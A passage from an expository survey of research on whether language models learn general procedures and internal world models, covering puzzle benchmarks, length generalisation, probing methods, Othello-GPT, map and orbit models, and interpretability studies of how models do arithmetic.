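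The number of moves in a puzzle is a poor measure of its difficulty. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Lawsen's explanation is that a simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require a choice among many possibilities. Shojaee and colleagues suspect the cause is that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Both explanations may be true.

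### Solving in stages

If a model fails only because the answer is long, it should do better when it can solve the puzzle a few moves at a time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position in each prompt and asking for a fixed number of further moves. The model still failed consistently at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle with four discs, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress.

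This is good evidence that output limits are not the whole explanation, but errors can still accumulate when the work is split. Eight discs still take 255 moves, and one mistake in any stage can spoil the result. Splitting the work also changes the problem slightly, because the model has to continue from positions in the middle of a solution. Written solutions nearly always begin with the full stack, so these positions may be as unfamiliar to the model as the one-move board was to Bhatia's 15-puzzle model.

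River Crossing gave the opposite result. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. With room for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so the same two crossings can repeat until everyone is over. With five pairs and room for three, few sequences work and most plausible moves lead to a dead end. Gemini could therefore repeat a simple routine for a long time but struggled with a shorter puzzle that demanded much more planning.

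Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let models act in a simulated Tower of Hanoi. The model made one move at a time and saw the resulting position, and the program blocked any illegal move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 collapsed at smaller sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once. This setup should help a model that has a procedure, since it no longer has to remember where the discs are and can recover from a bad move. But the models often returned to an earlier position and then repeated the moves that had led them back to it.

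Accumulating slips cannot easily explain this, because a single mistake no longer meant failure. The result suggests that these models had no method for choosing a good move from an arbitrary position, and that they did better in the usual format partly by following a familiar sequence. However, Su and colleagues ran each test only once, and they connected only the standard models to the simulation, not the reasoning versions.

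### Carrying out a plan

Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the test. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the first three words stood for 40, −15 and 7, the correct replies would be 40, 25 and 32.

Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But without a chain of thought, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50 percent until turn 69. The models' accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

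To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with their own and varied how many were wrong. They scored each turn by whether the model made the right change to the previous total, so an earlier mistake did not make a later reply count as wrong. The models still did worse at turn 100 the more errors the history contained. Very large models such as DeepSeek V3 were nearly perfect after a correct history but also got worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It may happen because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

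The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier reply was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each answer from scratch. The problem is one of performance, in the sense used for long division. The models could look up a number and add it, and their results improved when the experimenters removed the obstacle.

In another version, the model received many words at once and had to give only the final total. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek V3 could not handle more than about six words. For reasoning models, Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words at which a model was right at least 80 percent of the time. This was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the formula for accumulating error, Claude's score requires 99.95 percent accuracy per word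 and GPT-5's requires 99.99 percent, a difference of only 0.04 percentage points.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a long sum is easier than a long puzzle in one respect. A model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position after the previous move. So GPT-5's score does not guarantee that it could solve the puzzle with ten discs, even though 1,023 moves is fewer than 2,176 additions.

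The models in the Apple study are now far behind the best. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that the collapse came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). The article includes no scores on the puzzles. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, agrees that newer models can follow steps for longer, but thinks that most of the time they have probably just absorbed more examples of what the steps look like without learning the algorithm. His view, unlike Bubeck's, predicts that newer models will still fail beyond some greater length, and will go wrong earlier in puzzles that are longer than those they trained on. Scores at a few larger sizes would not settle the matter without a record of where the first errors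 occur.

### New maps and longer routes

Nobody outside the companies knows how many Tower of Hanoi solutions these models saw in training. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, avoided this difficulty by training small transformers from scratch to find shortest paths on maps. Each map was a grid with some connections blocked. Each model received a starting point and a destination and had to write the route as a string of compass directions, with no chain of thought.

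The model first trained on random walks across all the maps, from which it could learn which points were neighbours. It then trained on shortest paths from only one map. The researchers could therefore test new maps and longer routes separately.

The models found a shortest path over 90 percent of the time on maps where they had never practised the task, provided the routes were no longer than those in training. They had seen random walks on these maps, but random walks do not show which route is shortest. The models had therefore learned a way of finding short routes that carried over to other maps.

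Longer routes were much harder, even on the familiar map. To test whether errors were just accumulating, Tong and colleagues split each long route into halves that were within the training length and asked for each half separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves, asked separately | 84.6 | 79.6 |
| The whole route | 77.4 | 53.0 |
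| The whole route, when both halves were correct | 81.1 | 58.9 |

The models solved both halves of the longest routes about 80 percent of the time, but they solved only 53 percent of the whole routes. More chances to make a mistake can't explain this gap, because the 80 percent figure already counts mistakes in either half. Tong and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably combine pieces they could solve. But the models may instead have lacked training on distant destinations. When the halves were asked separately, the destination was always nearby, whereas a whole route required the model to head for a point further away than any in its training. Letting a model write down a halfway point first would show which explanation is right.

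Neither reinforcement learning nor extra attempts solved the problem. Reinforcement learning never did better than the best fine-tuned model, although it had succeeded with nested string functions. Taking the shortest of ten attempts raised the scores, but they still fell steeply as routes got longer. A few longer training examples did help. When routes of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1 percent of the training data, success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90 percent. Adding many more routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, and adding routes of 80 steps made the results worse. But once the training data include routes of 32 steps, a 30-step route no longer tests length generalisation. Because even a few longer examples can turn failure into success, a tester needs to know the length of the longest examples in the training data.

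### Chains of thought on unfamiliar problems

Tong and colleagues' models had to answer directly, but a chain of thought might extend a method further. Zhao, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), using models that had learned to write out their steps on an artificial task. The task had two basic operations on strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

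The models were perfect on combinations of operations from their training data. When trained on every pair except the second operation applied twice, they scored 0.01 percent on that pair, almost always getting the first step right and the final answer wrong. They also failed on problems with a number of operations they had not seen in training. After training only on four-letter strings, they failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to make four. Extra, missing or altered symbols in the prompt also lowered their scores. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

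The results are clear, but even a good learner would fail some of the tests. If every training example has four letters, "always write four letters" fits the data as well as the intended rule does. Two operations make only four possible pairs, so three example pairs give a model little reason to treat the operations as interchangeable parts. Deleting a letter from the string or altering the name of an operation can also remove information that the answer depends on. The models soon learned to solve the new kind of problem after a tiny amount of extra training in which it made up about 0.015 percent of the data. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on similar patterns in the training data, but the models may already have had most of what they needed, as with GPT-4's quick gains in base 9.

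They support their view with a mathematical bound,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training data grow.

Here R is the average loss, B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how different the training and test problems are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The bound only limits how bad the result can be, so it doesn't prove that unfamiliar problems lead to failure. If all the test problems are longer than any in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, which is compatible with anything from perfect answers to complete failure. Δ was also 1 for the shortest-path models, because their training questions and the questions on new maps had nothing in common, yet they were right over 90 percent of the time.

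In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objected that the model in an early version of the study, which had about 600,000 parameters, was too small to reason. Zhao and colleagues have since trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned two existing models of 8 and 14 billion, with similar results. This largely answers the objection about size, though the larger models still learned the task from narrow data.

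Goedecke also argues that applying operations in order is computation, not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. That limits what the study can show about mathematics or planning, but it matters less for whether models learn procedures, since applying operations in order is a very simple procedure. The remaining objection is that Zhao and colleagues did not test people, who also make more mistakes on unfamiliar problems. But a person who had seen only four-letter examples would probably not delete a letter from a five-letter string, though they might hesitate over it.

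## Looking for a model of the subject matter inside the network

Most of the tests so far evaluate a model by its answers. But a model that has learned a procedure should also hold the facts the procedure needs, just as someone who subtracts by borrowing has to keep track of the borrowed ten. For a board game, those facts are the positions of the pieces, and for directions through a city, they are the street map and the driver's current location. Researchers call this kind of internal description a world model. They often look for one in small networks trained on a single subject, because they then know what the description should contain.

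### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. A researcher uses one as follows.

1. Run the network on many inputs whose property is already known, such as sentences in which a linguist has marked the nouns and verbs.
2. Record the activations in one layer.
3. Train the probe to predict the property from those activations alone, without changing the network.
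4. Test the probe on new inputs.

A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network and can find more complicated patterns.

If the probe does well, the activations contain the information in a form that this kind of probe can extract. But the network may not have computed the answer, because the input contains the information too, and a powerful enough probe could do the computation. The network may also never use what the probe finds.

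Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, dealt with the first problem by giving the probe a second task with random labels. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be number 17. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. The control-task gap is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (Hewitt and Liang call this selectivity, but it is unrelated to the selectivity of models on the car-wash pairs.)

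Their linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a gap of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a gap of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe's accuracy on the real tags was slightly higher, but it is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the probe could learn random tags almost as well.

The gap is only a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in a sentence but always has the same random tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes read an untrained network, which means that this accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe.

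A better control targets the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from a model's activations at different positions. Success rates varied with position, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes still outperformed this control.

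### A board inside Othello-GPT

To find out whether a network uses the information, a researcher must intervene by changing the activations during a run so that the probe gives a different reading, then check whether the output changes to match.

The best-known example comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its training data contained only a symbol for each square played, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time,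 compared with 93 percent before training. Another version, trained without any games that opened on one particular square of the four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent, so it wasn't reciting games from its training data.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7 percent of squares. On an untrained network, they misclassified at least 25 percent, so most of their success came from what the network had learned.

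For the intervention, Li and colleagues picked a square, such as E6 with a white disc on it, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. Changing the disc's colour changes which moves are legal. If the new board allowed ten moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal ones and the legal ones that were missing. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board, compared with 0.12 after the intervention.

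In another 1,000 cases, they changed the board to one that no legal game could produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Matching move lists to similar lists in the training data can't easily explain this, because no list of legal moves leads to such a board.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT stores the board in a linear form, recording whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent rather than whether it is black or white. Li and colleagues had concluded that the form was nonlinear because linear probes for black and white had error rates above 20 percent. Those probes failed because a disc that stays black switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty",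 accuracy rose from about 75 percent to as much as 99.6 percent.

The intervention became simpler too. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added a multiple of one vector to the activations at each layer,

x′ = x + αv,

where x is the list of activations, v is the probe's direction for "mine" on that square, and α sets the strength. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The failure of the earlier linear probes shows that a probe can miss a representation because the researcher has guessed the wrong categories.

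Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. They compared the layer at which probes could first read the whole board correctly with the layer at which the correct moves first appeared. If the network always worked out its moves from the board, the board should be readable at an earlier layer. But from about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could often be enough. Yet changing the represented board in late positions still changed the predicted moves, cutting the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

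*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to larger architectures, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence that the models learn to represent the board.

### Places and dates in language models

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello, but *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) looked for world models in Llama 2, a family of general language models. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the models nearly 40,000 place names and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates of new places (an R² of 0.91). The figure was 86 percent for places in the United States but only 36 percent for places in New York City. Other probes predicted when historical figures died (84 percent) and when songs, films and books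 came out (89 percent).

A high score does not prove that the model contains a map. Suppose the model records only which country a place is in. The probe could learn from its own training data that France is at about 46 degrees north and put every French town in the middle of France. It would score well, because most places are much closer to the middle of their own country than to other countries, but the map would be in the probe, not the model.

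Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem and tested it by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself. This share rose from 7 to 16 percent with the country left out, while chance would give 50 percent. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not the right position. They call this weak evidence that the model has learned something like coordinates, because the model might instead record which regions a place belongs to, where those regions cross borders.

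Names also give clues to location through their spelling. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to judge a probe by how much it adds to such clues:

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score achievable from simple features of the input, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input. With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1, for example, a score of 0.9 is rescaled to 0.8. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies on geography, the Othello board, truth and the demographics of users. Some of their claims held up against a floor calculated from the input text alone, but the text largely explained others.

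None of this shows that Llama 2 uses the coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark also ran basic interventions on individual neurons that track place or time, and they take the results as strong evidence that the model uses the coordinates. A closer equivalent of the Othello test would shift a city's recorded position and check whether the model's answers about distances and neighbouring cities changed to match.

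*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an intervention on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers had found a pattern of activation that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern can affect the output, but the setting was too extreme to reveal much about the pattern's normal role.

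### Manhattan by taxi

Even if a network uses a fact in the cases tested, that fact may not be consistent with the others it has learned. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with directions through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network trained on the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another on routes that would be shortest if some streets were slower, and a third on random walks through the streets. All three gave valid routes for at least 96 percent of new pairs of places, and the first nearly always found the shortest route.

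The usual test of a world model is whether the network's next move is legal, but a network can pass it with almost no model of the game. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

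They therefore looked at longer continuations. In the taxi task, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. Anyone with a correct map would meet two conditions.

- **Compression.** Two routes that lead to the same state allow the same continuations, so the network should accept the same ones after both.
- **Distinction.** Two routes that lead to different states allow different continuations. For the shortest continuations that are legal after one route but not the other, the network should accept them after the first and reject them after the second.

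The network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1 percent. The table shows the results as percentages. For the last column, Vafa and colleagues replaced an average of one in ten of the network's turns with a random legal turn.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
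|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Shortest with varied speeds | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 3 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The first two networks did well on the older tests and badly on the new ones, but their low distinction scores are partly due to their training. A network trained only on shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so the 1 percent rule counts that turn as rejected.

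This excuse doesn't apply to compression, because the best way onward doesn't depend on how the taxi arrived. But compression is a very strict measure. A pair of routes fails if even one continuation counts as accepted after one route and rejected after the other, which can happen when its probability is 1.1 percent after the first and 0.9 percent after the second.

The detours avoid both problems, since the network only has to finish with a valid route. Replacing 1 percent of turns cut the first network's success rate from 99 to 69 percent. If it had a map, it could have recovered using only its current position and the destination. The network trained on random walks still succeeded 97 percent of the time when half its turns were replaced. This network was bigger than the first and had far more data. But the second network was just as big and had over ten times as many routes as the first,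 and it did no better than the first, so the variety of the routes seems to matter more than their number.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A model trained on random games passed both tests and handled detours, while one trained on championship games failed.

Even the random-walk network did not have a correct map. Vafa and colleagues drew the map that its routes implied, adding false streets only when a route could not be explained without them. The map included streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not explain the network's map.

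They also tested general language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, so its compression score was only 21 percent.

Later work has changed both the network and the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers helped substantially on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped. Its test also excludes journeys that need longer planning than those in training, because a model can fail them through bad planning even if its map is accurate. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the same taxi data to test another way of training models to form more consistent maps.

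### From orbits to forces

A model of the subject matter should also help with new tasks. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained the forces behind them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's laws. The network trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

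To find out what the network had learned, they used what they call an inductive bias probe, which examines how the network generalises from a few examples rather than reading its activations.

1. Specify the state that the world model says should matter. For orbits, this is the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, a different random formula turns the state into a number.
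3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Collect every copy's predictions for the same new inputs.
5. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions across the copies, and inputs with different states get different ones. Compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly.

The formulas are arbitrary, so no single prediction matters, only whether the network treats two inputs alike when their states are alike. This network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

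Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. By Newton's law,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. They used a program to search for a simple formula that matched the network's predictions. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not even include the distance. A search of this kind always returns some formula, so the network probably followed no simple law at all, rather than five strange ones. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions.

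The comparison with the oracle is not quite fair, because the oracle received the masses, while a small planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the network two known forces from each test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose movements around each other do reveal both masses, and that network failed too.

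They gave a smaller version of the test to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt listed a planet's positions and ten of the forces, without identifying them as forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. In the example prompt, multiplying each force by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212, so a model that recognised the pattern could have calculated the other forces. These models had surely read Newton's law many times, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

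### Kepler's method or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit network's failure partly to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. These tokens don't encode the order of the intervals, so the network has to learn from the data that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned the order only roughly, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate.

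Networks trained on the coordinates themselves predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens. Their training inputs included added noise so that they learned to cope with small errors. What these coordinate-trained networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. When they received the last 100, linear probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When they received only the last two, the probes recovered the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

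The networks that saw only two positions had little else to work with. Over a short interval of time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration,

and in these simulations the acceleration equals the force per unit of mass. A network that predicts the next position accurately from two others therefore has to compute something close to the force. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes, without interventions or the inductive bias probe, so they have not shown that these networks would do better on new tasks.

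Their result still changes how one should interpret the failure. Fitting an ellipse is a good procedure for predicting the orbit of one planet around a sun, and the networks that fitted ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions than those that computed forces. A network can therefore learn a general procedure for the task it was trained on without learning the laws that would help with a different task.

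### One description or several

The edits to Othello-GPT are good evidence against pure surface matching, at least for that network. It formed an internal description of the board, which its training data never included, and its moves followed the edited description even when no legal game could produce that board. But this doesn't show that the network relies on one complete description for everything.

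Vafa and colleagues also used their inductive bias probe on networks trained to play Othello, which tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Training rewards only the detail needed to determine legal moves, and a transformer has access to the full list of moves at each turn, so it doesn't need to store a complete board from one turn to the next. Even so, the networks kept much useful information about the board. After fine-tuning to say which colour had more discs, a transformer already trained on Othello was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one that started from scratch.

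Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models generally combine sophisticated mechanisms with simple heuristics, so one should ask which of the two handles a given task. A probe that works on ordinary inputs cannot show which of the two handles unusual inputs.

Bhatia's 15-puzzle model is a good candidate for such a test. It solved one scrambled board in 88 moves, which would be very hard without some record of where the tiles were. Yet on a board one move from solved, it tried to slide a tile that could not move. Bhatia tested only the model's behaviour, so the model may have had a wrong record of the board, or it may have ignored a correct one when choosing its move. A probe for the sixteen squares could help distinguish these. If the probe read the board correctly just before the illegal move, the next step would be to change a tile's recorded position and see whether the model's choice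 changed too.

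## Tracing the computation behind an answer

Changing a tile's recorded position could show whether the 15-puzzle model uses its record of the board, but not how it uses that record to choose a move. To study that step, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Much of this work is on arithmetic, where the right answer is known and there are several well-understood ways to reach it.

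### Swapping activations between two runs

Today's language models are built mainly from attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, while MLP layers process the information at a single position, using thousands of small units called neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs, to investigate which components Llama 3 8B uses for sums it answers without a chain of thought.

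1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and record the output of every component.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", which it correctly completes with 158, but replace one component's output with the recording from the first run.
3. Measure how much the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises.
4. Repeat this for every component, and average the results over many pairs of prompts.

If swapping a component moves the answer towards 38, that component carries information the answer depends on. If the answer doesn't change, the component may be irrelevant, or other components may perform the same function.

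The next check is whether the chosen components are enough on their own. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of every other component with its average over many arithmetic prompts, then calculated

F = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_model − N_none).

N is the model's score for the correct answer divided by its highest score for any answer. The subscripts stand for the circuit alone, a model with every component averaged out, and the intact model. F averaged 0.96 over the four basic operations. For addition, the circuit needed only six attention heads. The most important heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of those layers were enough.

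Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the 0.96 applies only to correct answers. Knowing where a computation happens also doesn't settle what the computation is. Researchers have answered that question most fully for a much smaller network.

### Addition on a set of dials

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means starting again from 0 after 112. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which becomes 17. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

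The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on the others, as a network that only memorised would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the network's parameters and activations. The network represents each number as a position on several circular dials. Suppose a dial has 113 marks and the hand moves 14 marks for each increase of 1. For the number 50, the hand moves 700 marks, which is six full turns and 22 marks. For 80, it stops at mark 103. Adding 22 and 103 gives 125, which is 12 marks past a full turn, and the hand also stops at mark 12 for the number 17.

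The network stores each position as a sine and a cosine, and combines two positions with a standard identity,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113

and k is the number of marks per step. It then gives every possible answer c a score,

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The sum runs over five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the αs are weights. For 50 + 80 and c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so each wave has completed a whole number of cycles and its cosine is 1. If every weight is 1, the score is 5 for c = 17 and about −2.0 for c = 18. A single wave would barely separate 17 from some other candidates. With k = 14 alone, 9 and 25 score 0.998, while 17 scores 1. With all five waves, the next-highest score is 2.6, for 1 and 33.

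This formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while keeping only those five improved them, lowering the loss by 70 percent.

Nanda and colleagues repeated these checks on earlier versions of the network to find out when the method had formed. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually switched to using the waves on the training pairs, but its performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. That performance improved suddenly only when training removed the memorised answers. Training penalised large parameters, which favoured the waves because they need smaller parameters than memorisation does. Without a constraint of this kind, the network never generalised.

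After 9,000 passes, the network already had most of a general method in place, but a tester who looked only at its answers would have concluded that it had merely memorised. The finished method is a procedure for addition modulo 113, though not one taught in schools. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same task.

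### Partial rules, a helix and two paths

Language models that learn arithmetic from ordinary text seem to use less tidy methods. Nikankin and colleagues checked which problems activated each important neuron in Llama 3 8B. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others responded when the first number was even, or when a number had a certain last digit. For each operation, 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons followed a partial rule of this kind. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

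Such rules can single out an answer that none of them determines alone. For 226 − 68, a rule for results from 150 to 180 supports 31 candidates. Of those, a rule for results ending in 8 supports only 158, 168 and 178. A further rule for results from 130 to 160 would put 158 ahead of the other two.

When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons assigned to one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent. Accuracy fell less on other problems, so the neurons matter most where their rules apply. But the team matched neurons to rules loosely. It chose the list of possible rules after looking at the neurons, and a neuron could qualify for a rule if only 60 percent of the problems that activated it most fitted that rule.

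Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something closer to the small network's dials. They studied sums of numbers up to 99 in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used. They found that the activations for a number a approximately fit

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term places the numbers along a line, and each value of T adds a circle that repeats every T numbers. The matrix C converts these nine quantities into activations. The representation is called a helix because stretching a circle along a line produces one. The circle with T = 10 represents the last digit, and the one with T = 2 represents whether the number is odd or even. To add 36 and 59, the model would turn the T = 10 circle by 6 and then by 9, ending at 5. It would turn the T = 100 circle by 36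 and then by 59, ending at 95.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with a different first number and swapped in activations for the original number. Activations rebuilt from the nine quantities had up to 86 percent of the effect of the real activations. Attention heads bring the two helices to the final position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that turns two helices into one, but they suspect that it uses the same kind of identity as the small network. The helix captured less of what the model uses in some other tasks, such as whole-number division.

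*Circuit Tracing* introduces a third method, used by researchers at Anthropic. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they train a replacement for the MLP layers, made of "features" that each tend to stand for one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features strengthen which others on the way to the answer. The graph describes the replacement, so they test its predictions by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

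In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, about 92. The other finds the last digit, using features that work like an entry in a table of single-digit sums, where a 6 and a 9 give a 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The same table features were active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as journal references, where the year can be worked out from the volume number.

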